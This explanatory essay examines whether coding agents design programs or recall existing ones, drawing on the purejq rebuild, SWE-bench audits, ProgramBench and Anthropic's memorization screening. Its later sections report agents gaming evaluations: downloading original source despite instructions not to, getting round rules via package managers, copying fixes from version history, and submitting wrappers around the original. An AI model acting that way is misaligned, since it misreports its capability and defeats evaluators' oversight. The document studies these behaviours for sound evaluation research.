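# Recall of existing implementations versus genuine synthesis in software built by coding agents

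## What separates recalling a program from designing one?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it submits a program. By 2026 such agents could produce whole working databases, compilers and libraries from a written description. Their models learned to program from very large collections of public source code, which already contain many programs of these kinds. An agent may therefore have worked its program out from the description, or it may have reproduced, closely or loosely, code in the model's training data. Researchers try to tell which happened by auditing the agent's run, comparing its code with older code, testing what the model has memorized, altering familiar tasks, and setting tasks that no existing program fulfils. The answer affects how much we can conclude from a passing test suite.

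One example is jq, a command-line program for searching and reshaping JSON, a text format for structured records. The query `.users[] | select(.age > 26) | .name` returns the names of all users over 26. *How a pure-Python jq ended up 40x faster than the C bindings* describes how adam2go built a new version in Python, called purejq, in a day with Anthropic's model Claude. adam2go, a product manager, could not review the code line by line and so measured success with jq's own test suite. purejq passes 751 of the suite's 781 cases.

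The list *awesome jq* names seven public implementations of the jq language, including gojq in Go and jaq in Rust. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of code models often gather training data from public repositories, so Claude had very probably seen several complete versions of jq before it wrote purejq. We therefore can't tell from the score of 751 whether Claude designed purejq or remembered it.

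### Basic terms

A specification describes what a program must do, and it can be a document or a working program. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 186 whole-program tasks, gives the agent an empty workspace and a document of typically 17,000 characters. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a program's documentation and a compiled copy that it may run but not read. The benchmark's 200 tasks include jq.

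The reference implementation is the existing program, usually open source, that someone made the task from or compares the agent's program against. For the jq task in ProgramBench, it is jq. Both benchmarks grade the agent's program with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. purejq had no hidden tests, because adam2go keeps a copy of jq's test suite in the project's code repository, *purejq*, and runs it at every change.

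A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff, so the model cannot recall a program that first appeared after that date. It may or may not have seen an earlier program. Half of the repositories behind ProgramBench were at least about eight years old, so for most of its tasks the original program had been public long before the tested models' training ended.

Recall here means producing code from what the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) store about an existing implementation. Lookup means fetching the original during the agent's run, from the web, from version history or from the machine it works on. Ding and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cut the agent off from the network in their main experiments, which prevents web lookup but not recall.

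### Synthesis, retrieval and recitation

*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes synthesis, retrieval and recitation, using the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. A model synthesizes the algorithm when it reasons from the problem statement to a solution, deriving logic it has not seen in that exact form. It retrieves the algorithm when it rebuilds a known method from its weights, perhaps in wording that no one has used before. It recites the algorithm when it reproduces a stored stretch of training text nearly word for word, and the output is then correct only because the stored text was.

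Synthesis, retrieval and recitation should fail in different ways. Synthesis may fail when the problem is new and hard. Retrieval gets worse as the request differs more from the form in which the model learned the algorithm, for instance when the network is given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of links. Recitation fails when the model has no stored text that fits. Users can use these differences to predict where a model will have trouble. If it is reciting, they get no warning that it will fail on the next, slightly different request.

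In practice, it is harder to tell from a failure whether a model recalled a program or designed it. Maveli and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a Java program to find the bridges of a network, the links whose removal would cut it in two. The program found the right bridges but left out a sorting step that the task required. This fits their description of retrieval failure, in which a model knows the algorithm but gets a detail wrong. But a model deriving the method from scratch could also forget to sort.

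Maveli and colleagues also compared the code that different models wrote for the same problems in AlgoREval, their benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms. Fifteen models, most of them small, passed 41% of the benchmark's tasks. Across 2,625 pairs of programs, the mean textual similarity was 0.21, where 1 means identical, and no pair matched exactly. In a second comparison, a language model rated 80% of 2,215 pairs as using the same underlying approach. They interpret the two results together as a sign of retrieval, in which the models arrive at the same algorithm but write the code differently.

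That reading is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. The comparison is only between models and does not include their training text, so two models reciting different sources could also score low. There are also few sensible ways to write a named algorithm, so models that derived one independently would often share an approach. Maveli and colleagues concede that output alone cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis. To separate them, researchers would have to trace which training examples influenced a given piece of code, or find tests on which a retrieved program and a synthesized one would behave differently.

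The size of the program also matters. Dijkstra's algorithm fits on a page, so it makes some sense to ask whether a model retrieved it. purejq contains a parser, an evaluator, sorting, date handling and much else. Some of these parts are textbook material, but their combination may still be new, and a single verdict on the whole program would hide that difference.

### Four levels of recall

An agent can recall a program's text, its logic, its architecture, or what its tests expect.

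Copied text is the easiest sign of recall to check. Ding and colleagues split the agents' code into overlapping sequences of twelve tokens (a token is a small unit such as a name or a bracket) and counted how many also occurred in the reference implementation. The highest share was 98%, in a program by Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had no network access and had started from an empty workspace, so the text most likely came from the model's weights.

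A program's logic can stay the same even when all of its wording changes. For example, a jq expression may yield several results, so every implementation needs a way to pass them along. A model could reuse that scheme from a Go or Rust version in Python without the two programs sharing a line. Meeus and colleagues study a strict form of this, functional memorization, in which a model reproduces a training example's behavior in different wording and a comparable model that never saw the example does not.

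A program's architecture is its division into files and modules, its main data structures, and the way its parts call each other. Tests seldom check this, so *The Code of Theseus* (2026), an experiment in which agents rebuild Python libraries from recovered design documents, measures it separately by checking whether the agent groups the same code together as the original did, even if the module names differ. A match need not come from memory, since the agent also received a list of modules to create, which reveals part of the structure. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that agent-written programs that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of three code files, against fifteen in the originals. Those agents evidently did not recall the original layout or did not use it, but the small number of files is little evidence of where the logic inside them came from.

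The last level leaves the fewest traces in the code. If a project's public test suite was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the inputs the graders will use and the outputs they expect. Yang and colleagues had an agent write their hidden tests and told it to include any suitable tests already in the repository. The agent being tested can't see those reused tests during the run, but they may be in its model's training data. Ding and colleagues wrote new suites and consulted the old ones only to identify intended behaviour and edge cases.

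Error messages could reveal this kind of knowledge, because the logic of a query language doesn't determine their wording. An agent that reproduces one exactly has found the wording in the documentation or a visible test, has seen the original program produce it, or remembers it. In a few of purejq's 30 failures, its error message is worded differently from jq's.

A program can be recalled at one level and new at another. purejq is probably a mixture, so the useful question is which parts came from where. None of the seven listed implementations is in Python, so there is no obvious source for word-for-word recall of the whole program. A model would have had plenty to draw on for the logic, and the package's listing, *purejq*, places the tool "in the spirit of" gojq and jaq. But even the evidence about logic is ambiguous. purejq keeps large integers exact where jq rounds them, and adam2go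 compares this to gojq. Python's own integers are exact too, so an agent that had never met gojq could easily have ended up with the same behaviour. Other choices look fitted to Python. purejq turns each query into a chain of Python functions once, then reuses it, and it uses Python's built-in sorting routine where it can. An agent could not have copied those choices in finished form from a C or Go program, though turning a query into functions is an old technique in interpreters. The test cases were openly taken straight from jq.

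### Four ways for two programs to be the same

To say that a part came from somewhere, one must first say when two pieces of code count as the same. Software engineers faced this long before coding agents, because programmers copy code and then have to find the copies when a bug turns up. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, sort such "clones" into four types. The following six-line Python function does the job of the jq query above:

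```python
def names_over(users, limit):
    found = []
    for user in users:
        if user["age"] > limit:
            found.append(user["name"])
    return found
```

A Type I clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def names_over(users, limit):
    found = []    # names to return

    for user in users:
        if user["age"]>limit:
            found.append( user["name"] )
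    return found
```

In a Type II clone the names, fixed values or data types may change as well. The structure stays the same, statement for statement:

```python
def pick(rows, floor):
    out = []
    for row in rows:
        if row["age"] > floor:
            out.append(row["name"])
    return out
```

A Type III clone is a copy that someone has edited further, by adding, removing or changing statements:

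```python
def pick(rows, floor):
    out = []
    for row in rows:
        if "age" not in row:
            continue
        if row["age"] > floor:
            out.append(row["name"])
    return out
```

The edit changes what the function does. The earlier versions would crash on a record without an age, but this one skips the record. So a Type III clone can be closer to the original in text than in behaviour.

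With Type IV it is the other way round. The function computes the same thing as the original by different code:

```python
def select_names(rows, floor):
    return [r["name"] for r in rows if r["age"] > floor]
```

Roy and Cordy connect textual similarity with copying, since it often results from copy and paste. They don't make this connection for Type IV clones, because two programmers may write the same logic without either having seen the other's code. Any correct implementation of jq is a Type IV clone of jq, however it was written, so a passing test suite for purejq is evidence only of Type IV similarity.

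Longer matches are stronger evidence of copying. Many Python programmers would write something close to the first version above unprompted, so a six-line match is poor evidence, but a match of six hundred lines would be hard to explain any other way. Specialists have never agreed on what counts as a clone. Roy and Cordy report minimum clone sizes of 6, 15 and 50 lines in different studies, and an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones that software had flagged. Any estimate of the percentage of an agent's code that is copied therefore depends on the minimum length and the definition of a clone used.

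A low textual match also doesn't show that a program was written independently. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) examines agents told to reimplement a project with the original in their workspace, using programs written without the original at hand as the control. This is closer to lookup than to recall, but the same caution applies because a model can reword what it remembers as well as what it reads.

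The clone types cover code fragments, so they mainly apply to the levels of text and logic. An agent can borrow a division into modules, or remember a test case, without producing a matching fragment.

### Engineers reuse what they know

This may seem to hold agents to a standard that nobody applies to people, since human engineers reuse existing work constantly. Roy and Cordy identify the reuse of code, logic, design or entire systems as the main reason for duplicated code, and cite an estimate that 5% to 20% of normal industrial source code is duplicated. A programmer who needs a driver for a new family of hardware may well start from the driver for a similar family. Few clients would want an engineer to invent a new sorting method when a known one would do.

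The objection is right that recall is not a fault in itself. Recalling a sound algorithm is often better engineering than deriving a new one, and purejq is just as useful to someone who wants jq inside a Python program whether Claude recalled it or designed it. But the difference matters when we use the program to judge Claude's ability. If Claude mostly recalled purejq, the program is good evidence that Claude can rewrite well-known tools in another language, which is valuable. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could build a query tool for a language that exists only as a specification, because Claude would have to make for itself the kinds of decisions that jq's developers had already made.

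## What does passing the tests show if the program or its tests were already known?

When an agent's program passes its tests, people tend to conclude that the program works on the tested inputs and that the agent can build programs of this kind. If the agent recalled the program or its tests, this weakens the first conclusion only slightly but the second a great deal.

A test only compares a program's output with an expected answer, so purejq passes the same test cases whether Claude designed it or remembered it. Remembered code can even be a reason to trust a program on untested inputs, because a model that reuses the logic of a mature tool also reuses its developers' fixes for odd cases. But if the agent remembers the tests, passing them is weaker evidence about the rest of the program, because the agent can make the tested inputs work and neglect similar ones.

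Passing the tests is strong evidence that an agent is capable only if a capable agent would pass much more often than an incapable one. If an incapable agent could also pass by remembering the program or its tests, a pass is weak evidence.

### What one pass is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an agent can build small databases from a description. We give it a task unlike anything in its training data, which a capable agent would pass 60% of the time and an incapable one 5%, perhaps because the tests are lenient. Out of 200 agents, half of them capable, 60 capable agents and 5 incapable ones would pass. So if our agent passes, the chance that it is capable is 60 in 65, or about 92%.

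Next we set a task whose solution is in the training data. A capable agent passes 90% of the time, but an incapable one now passes 70% of the time, because remembering the program is usually enough. Of the same 200 agents, 90 capable and 70 incapable ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that an agent is capable from 50% to about 56% (90 in 160).

| Task | Capable agent passes | Incapable agent passes | Chance the agent is capable after a pass | After a failure |
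|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Recallable | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Even chance of either | 75% | 37.5% | 67% | 29% |

The ratio between the two pass rates determines how much a pass should change our assessment of the agent. It is 12 for the unseen task and about 1.3 for the recallable one. It would take ten passes on recallable tasks to match one pass on an unseen task, assuming the ten are independent, which is doubtful if all ten programs were in the same training data. Failures are still informative, and failing a task the agent could have remembered counts slightly more against it than failing an unseen one.

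The last row of the table shows the usual situation, in which we don't know whether the agent could have recalled the solution. A pass then raises the chance to only 67%. Not knowing is enough to remove most of the evidence a pass would otherwise give, so it is worth trying to find out where a program came from.

Someone could object that a whole database or compiler is too large to recall, so an incapable agent would pass far less often than 70% of the time. If the rate were 10%, a pass would raise the chance that the agent is capable to 90%, and recall would hardly matter. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a large program an agent can reproduce from memory alone, and the answer will vary by program and model.

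### What a benchmark score averages

A benchmark score can combine results from tasks the agent could recall and tasks it has not seen, without showing the mix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent could recall 30% of a benchmark's tasks and passes 90% of those, while it passes 50% of the unseen ones. Its score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. This overstates the 50% success rate that a user who needs something new should expect, and understates the 90% that a user who wants another version of a well-known tool should expect.

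Mixing the two kinds of task can also rank models in the wrong order. Another model that passes 60% of each kind scores 60% and ranks lower, though it would better serve the user with the new need. If the next version of the first model passed every recallable task, its score would rise to 65% without any improvement on unseen tasks.

Leaving out the recallable tasks does not fully correct the score. Programs that are common in training data may also be simpler or better documented than the rest, and these differences could explain part of the gap between 90% and 50%.

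### Tests that require unstated choices

In both examples the agent remembers the program. It may also remember what the tests expect, which helps most when the tests check details that the specification doesn't mention. Every specification leaves some choices open, such as the name of a function, the wording of an error message or the order of a list. The original developers made those choices, and their tests often check them, because developers write tests for their own program and have no reason to allow for a different one.

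When a test suite checks choices that the specification doesn't state, an agent working only from the specification has to guess them. Suppose the suite checks three such choices, and a good engineer has an even chance of matching each. A program with no other faults would then pass one time in eight. An agent that remembers the original program makes the same three choices as the original developers and passes. The suite can therefore fail a capable agent and pass a weaker one that remembers the original.

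The clearest recorded cases come from benchmarks in which agents repair an existing program instead of building a new one.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue reported on GitHub with the code change that resolved it. The agent receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the change, and must write its own change. Hidden tests check whether that change resolves the issue without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

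In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It gives two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*: many of the tests are faulty, and models have seen the solutions.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems: in 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% the tests checked functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. In total, about 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not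 audit the other 362.

In one flawed problem, the task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in a diagram. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. Another flawed problem comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where the original change resolved three issues in one function. The agent is given a description of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described and then failed on the other two. An agent that remembered the original change would know about all three.

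OpenAI found that one of its own models, GPT-5.2, benefited from this kind of memory. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` was introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. So a model can learn what a test expects from other documents, and removing every test file from the training data would not have prevented this.

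OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix, the tests and 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three tested models reproduced the reference fix, or exact wording from the task, for some problems.

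The published examples are not equally strong. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier and produced a one-character correction to Django's rule for valid usernames, with the right file and line numbers, which is hard to explain except by memory. GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of a description and wrote the exact condition that the real fix had added to Django's login code. But it put the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another label, so its version would turn away some valid logins. A model can evidently remember a fix well enough to prove exposure and still get it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so any agent working on the problem would have found them in the project it was given. The quotation shows that the model had seen Astropy's source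 code, but it is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems the models could reproduce, so we can't use its probe to work out how many points of a score came from memory. It also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, because they have learned details that the tests require and the description leaves out.

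OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. Its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, after the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one task, the prompt asks for a line that starts with one space but the hidden tests require two, so an agent fails if it follows the prompt and passes if it remembers how the original program formats the line. Other tests were too loose, which was the fault human reviewers cited most often in 9.4% of the tasks. An incomplete fix could pass those tests, so passing them does not reliably show even that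 the program works.

### How Anthropic screens its scores

Anthropic still reports SWE-bench scores and tries to measure how much memorization contributes to them. It describes its method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on capabilities and safety published with the model in April 2026. Although the company filters its training data, it says signs of memorization remain in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version.

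In the screen, a Claude model compares each agent's finished code with the reference fix and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent memorized the fix. The model gives more weight to word-for-word matches where the agent could have written the code differently, and to matching comments with distinctive wording. Anthropic tells it to discount overlap that a competent programmer would have produced anyway. A simpler, rule-based check looks for large amounts of identical comment text. If either check flags any attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic marks the problem as possibly memorized, removes it for every model, and recalculates the scores. No single probability cutoff is obviously correct, so Anthropic repeats the calculation with cutoffs across the whole range.

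Anthropic chose a cutoff of 0.7 to catch as many cases as possible, and at that cutoff the screen removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview leads the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on the full SWE-bench Verified and by 24 on the full SWE-Bench Pro. Removing the flagged problems shrinks its lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

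That is good evidence about whether the newer model is better than the older one, but it does not show that memory was unimportant on the flagged problems. When Anthropic puts the flagged problems back, the older models' pass rates fall while Mythos Preview's stays about level. Anthropic itself says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems.

The screen's main weakness is that it looks for copied text. If an agent remembers only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` and writes everything else itself, its code shares that one name with the reference fix, and an auditor looking for copied passages would probably let it through. Some runs are also hard to classify. In one case in the system card, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, but at the end appeared to recall the reference fix and submitted the exact helper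 functions from that fix.

If the 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could score above about 84% on SWE-bench Verified by skill alone. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Each model would then have solved at least 50 of the flawed problems by some means other than skill. Near-perfect scores on tests that reject correct solutions are a reason to question the results, but this evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, o3 may have solved some of them some of the time, and a strong model may guess a conventional function name correctly.

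Anthropic's headline scores include the flagged problems. For Mythos Preview, it also published a graph of the scores at each cutoff. It disclosed less about Claude Opus 4.7, whose announcement states only that the lead over Opus 4.6 holds without the flagged problems. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic advertised the full score of 64.3% without identifying the flagged problems, which makes comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 58.6%, unreliable. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers for Opus 4.7, but this appears to be a misreading. For Mythos 5, Anthropic refers readers to the April card for its screening. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) still has a section on SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

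Raghavendra and colleagues screened their own benchmark, which includes 70 tasks in reorganizing existing code. For each passing agent, they counted the lines that appeared in both the agent's additions and the reference solution, then divided by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. They take this to mean that agents share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference and write the rest independently. But this measure understates the share of matching lines. If two changes are equally long, 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines match, and 0.35 means about half. Much of the overlap may have come from the tasks themselves, since reorganizing code involves moving existing lines around. Even with these averages, a few agents could have reproduced a solution almost completely.

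Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The list of hidden requirements would be especially useful here because, unlike a screen for copied text, it shows where an agent could have gained from knowing the original.

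### New tests for known programs

Researchers can also replace the tests instead of screening the scores. Earlier whole-program benchmarks often graded agents with the original project's own test suite, which may call internal helper functions that a correct new program need not contain. For each of the 186 tasks in E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues had a software engineer write a new suite with the help of a language model. The new tests use the program only through its public interface and check only what a user could observe.

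The engineer wrote the specification after the tests and compared the two one check at a time. Everything a test required had to appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention in the field. Where a test depended on a choice the specification left open, the engineer either added the choice to the specification or loosened the test to accept any reasonable answer. Under these rules, the name `get_annotation` would have had to be added to the description or removed from the tests.

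Language models then reviewed each task. One reviewer saw the tests and the original code but not the specification, and judged whether the tests covered the program's main functions. Another saw the specification and the tests but not the original code, and looked for requirements missing from the specification. Withholding the code from this reviewer makes sense, because anyone who knows the original can easily overlook a gap in its description. But a model that remembers the original from training could overlook the same gap even without being shown the code. Finally, agents attempted the tasks, and a reviewer decided for each failure whether the agent or the task was at fault.

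An agent solves a task only if its program installs in a clean environment and passes every hidden test. The median task has 38 hidden tests. Ding and colleagues ran 13 models four times each, and the share of tasks solved ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. They also used Claude Opus 5 to judge the failures in 744 attempts by four models, including itself. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts, and removing those failures would have turned 16 attempts into passes. Because the judge looked only at failures, the audit checks whether the tests were fair to agents that failed but provides no evidence about how the others passed.

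For comparison, Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, which a different team released in 2025. It also asks agents to write a whole program from a document, in 104 Python tasks, but it grades them with each project's own test suite. Eleven of the models solved between 7.7% and 14.4% of the tasks. These are results for seven of the 13:

| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
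| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

NL2Repo-Bench does not seem harder than E2E-SWE in other respects. Its original programs are smaller, with a median between 1,500 and 4,000 lines against 7,360 in E2E-SWE, and the agents wrote less while working on them. Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many of its tasks effectively unsolvable, though they did not audit the tasks to confirm this. It would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol solves five times as many E2E-SWE tasks as Gemini 3.6 Flash but slightly fewer NL2Repo-Bench tasks.

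If the explanation is right, memory should help more on NL2Repo-Bench, because an agent that remembers the original can meet requirements that the document leaves out. The results give this slight support. The five models with the highest peak overlap between their E2E-SWE programs and the original code are also the top five on NL2Repo-Bench, and two of them, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, rank only ninth and eighth on E2E-SWE. Ding and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and it could easily be chance, because they ran NL2Repo-Bench once per model and only one task separates the fifth model from the sixth.

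New tests largely remove the advantage of remembering the old ones, but the agent may still remember the program. All 186 tasks come from public projects, so the figure of 67.7% may be a mixture like the 62% in the invented example. E2E-SWE is good evidence that an agent could have built the program from the specification alone, but even fair tests can't establish whether it did. The protection may also weaken with time, because Meta has put the benchmark's code on GitHub, and any tests published there can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect public copies and asks developers to filter training data strictly for canary strings, which are marker texts that identify benchmark material.

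### Bugs that come with the program

Recall also weakens the conclusion about the program in one respect. Test authors usually check a new suite by running it on the original program. E2E-SWE uses the original project as its reference solution, so its tests have to accept whatever the original does on the inputs they cover. If the original contains a bug and an agent reproduces it from memory, those tests will not catch it.

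Suppose a date library wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A model that recalls the library's logic will probably reproduce the mistake. If no test covers February 1900, both the recalled program and a correct one pass. If a test does cover it and takes its expected answer from the original, the recalled program passes and the correct one fails. Ding and colleagues' rules would require the specification to state such odd behavior, which is fairer to the agent but still leaves the bug in place. In either case, a pass shows that the program agrees with the original on the tested dates, not that it handles dates correctly.

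Whether an agent recalled a program matters when that program is used to check the original. Engineers sometimes run two versions of a program on the same input and investigate where their outputs differ. This method misses mistakes that both versions make, and a recalled version may repeat the original's. Catching those mistakes requires expected answers from another source, such as a published standard or a calculation by hand. When the outputs do differ, the original may be the one that's wrong. For example, jq rounds large integers, so purejq, which gets them exactly right, would fail a test that took its expected value from jq.

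## Did the agent look the original up while it worked?

An agent can submit a near-copy of an existing program even if its model never memorized any of it, by downloading the source code while it works or finding a copy on the machine. The submitted files can look the same whether the agent looked the code up or recalled it, so we have to rule out lookup before attributing a match to what the model learned in training. The 98% overlap that Ding and colleagues found points to recall only because that agent had no way to look the original up.

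Lookup is the easier of the two to rule out, because it happens outside the model. Researchers can remove copies of the original before the run and read the transcript afterwards, which lists the agent's commands and their results.

### Routes to the original

| Route | Control |
|---|---|
| The web, including code hosts, their mirrors and package registries | Block the network, or allow a connection only to the model itself |
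| Version history in the workspace, which may contain the later change that solved the task | Delete the history and start a new one with a single commit |
| Package caches, where a package manager keeps source code it has downloaded | Prepare the task in one container (an isolated environment with its own files) and run the agent in another |
| Installed copies of the same program, often a later version | Search the agent's environment for them and remove them |

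An agent can search version history without network access. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the testers deliberately left the full history of bluemonday, a Go package that cleans unsafe HTML, in the workspace. The agent searched the history for the reported issue's number, found the original fix and followed it almost line for line. The testers normally provide a repository with a single commit.

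Some tasks require network access. The benchmark *VulnBump* (2026) asks agents to fix dependencies with known security flaws, so they need to download newer versions. It removes the history and blocks GitHub and several mirrors, but leaves package registries and the rest of the web open. An agent might still find the project's own fix there, for instance in a later release.

Other benchmarks set rules and check the record of each run afterwards. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids web fetching and commands that display version history. Where the testers can't disable those history commands, they search the record and fail any successful run that used them. This search can miss an agent that reads the history another way, and it also fails an agent that looked at the history for ordinary reasons. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*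 requires a record of every passing run on its command-line tasks and gives no credit for solutions found on the internet, which it calls the most common loophole.

### ProgramBench with internet access

ProgramBench, released in May 2026 by Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, tests whether agents can rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. To keep agents from looking up the original, the team tried rules and detection before settling on blocking network access. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the media converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent may use any programming language and must submit source code with a build script. Hidden tests compare the new program's output, exit codes and files with the original's. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task, and about a fifth of them come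 from the projects' own test suites.

None of the nine models fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These models had probably seen many of the originals in training, so the low scores suggest that they couldn't recall whole programs accurately enough to pass. They may also have avoided using what they recalled, because their instructions were to work from the program's behavior even if they recognized it.

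In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out from a program's help text which GitHub project it came from, then downloaded the source. To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to look for the source code. Nine model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, read the commands in every run, and a task was flagged if at least five judges found a violation. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, source lookup accounted for 79% to 95% of the flags. The other type of violation was submitting a thin wrapper around the original program.

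The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for those three models. Many of the disputes concerned package caches. While rebuilding handlr, a Rust program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that handlr depends on. Five judges called this lookup, but four didn't, because handlr's own code was not among the files. On another task, the same model fetched the online documentation of the original project's package. Four judges called that lookup, and five didn't.

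These disputes matter more for deciding whether an agent cheated than for deciding where its code came from. If the agent's program had contained long passages of handlr's own code, the libraries could not have supplied them, whether or not the judges objected to reading libraries. To trace a passage, we need to know whether the agent saw it during the run, and a complete record can usually show this.

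Yang and colleagues nevertheless decided to block the internet entirely. As they added rules, the more capable models found ways around them, for example by downloading the source through a package manager instead of from GitHub. The rules were also hard to word. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to rebuild FFmpeg, was unsure whether it could download a library stored in the same repository as FFmpeg's source. The judges were divided too, so trying to detect violations afterward could not replace preventing them.

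Yang and colleagues also had to seal the agent's environment. At first, they had a separate agent compile each program and delete its source code, but it often missed leftover build files, which the tested agent then found. The final version copies only the compiled program into a fresh container and replaces the version history with one anonymous commit. To limit recall, they separately tried making agents use a different programming language from the original's.

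### How much lookup adds to a score

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit of lookup on SWE-Bench Pro by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the whole record of each run, but not whether the run had passed. It found that the agent had copied the merged fix or the corrected file nearly word for word from the public web in 57% of the runs, and had taken the fix from the version history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

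Cursor then replaced the history with a single commit, blocked most of the network and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Standard set-up | Restricted set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Together, the two results show that agents often look up fixes they could have produced anyway. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 55% of all tasks. Yet the model's score fell by only 14 points when Cursor restricted access. Even if all the lost tasks were among that 55%, the model still solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously retrieved. The restricted scores don't distinguish fixes it designed from fixes it remembered.

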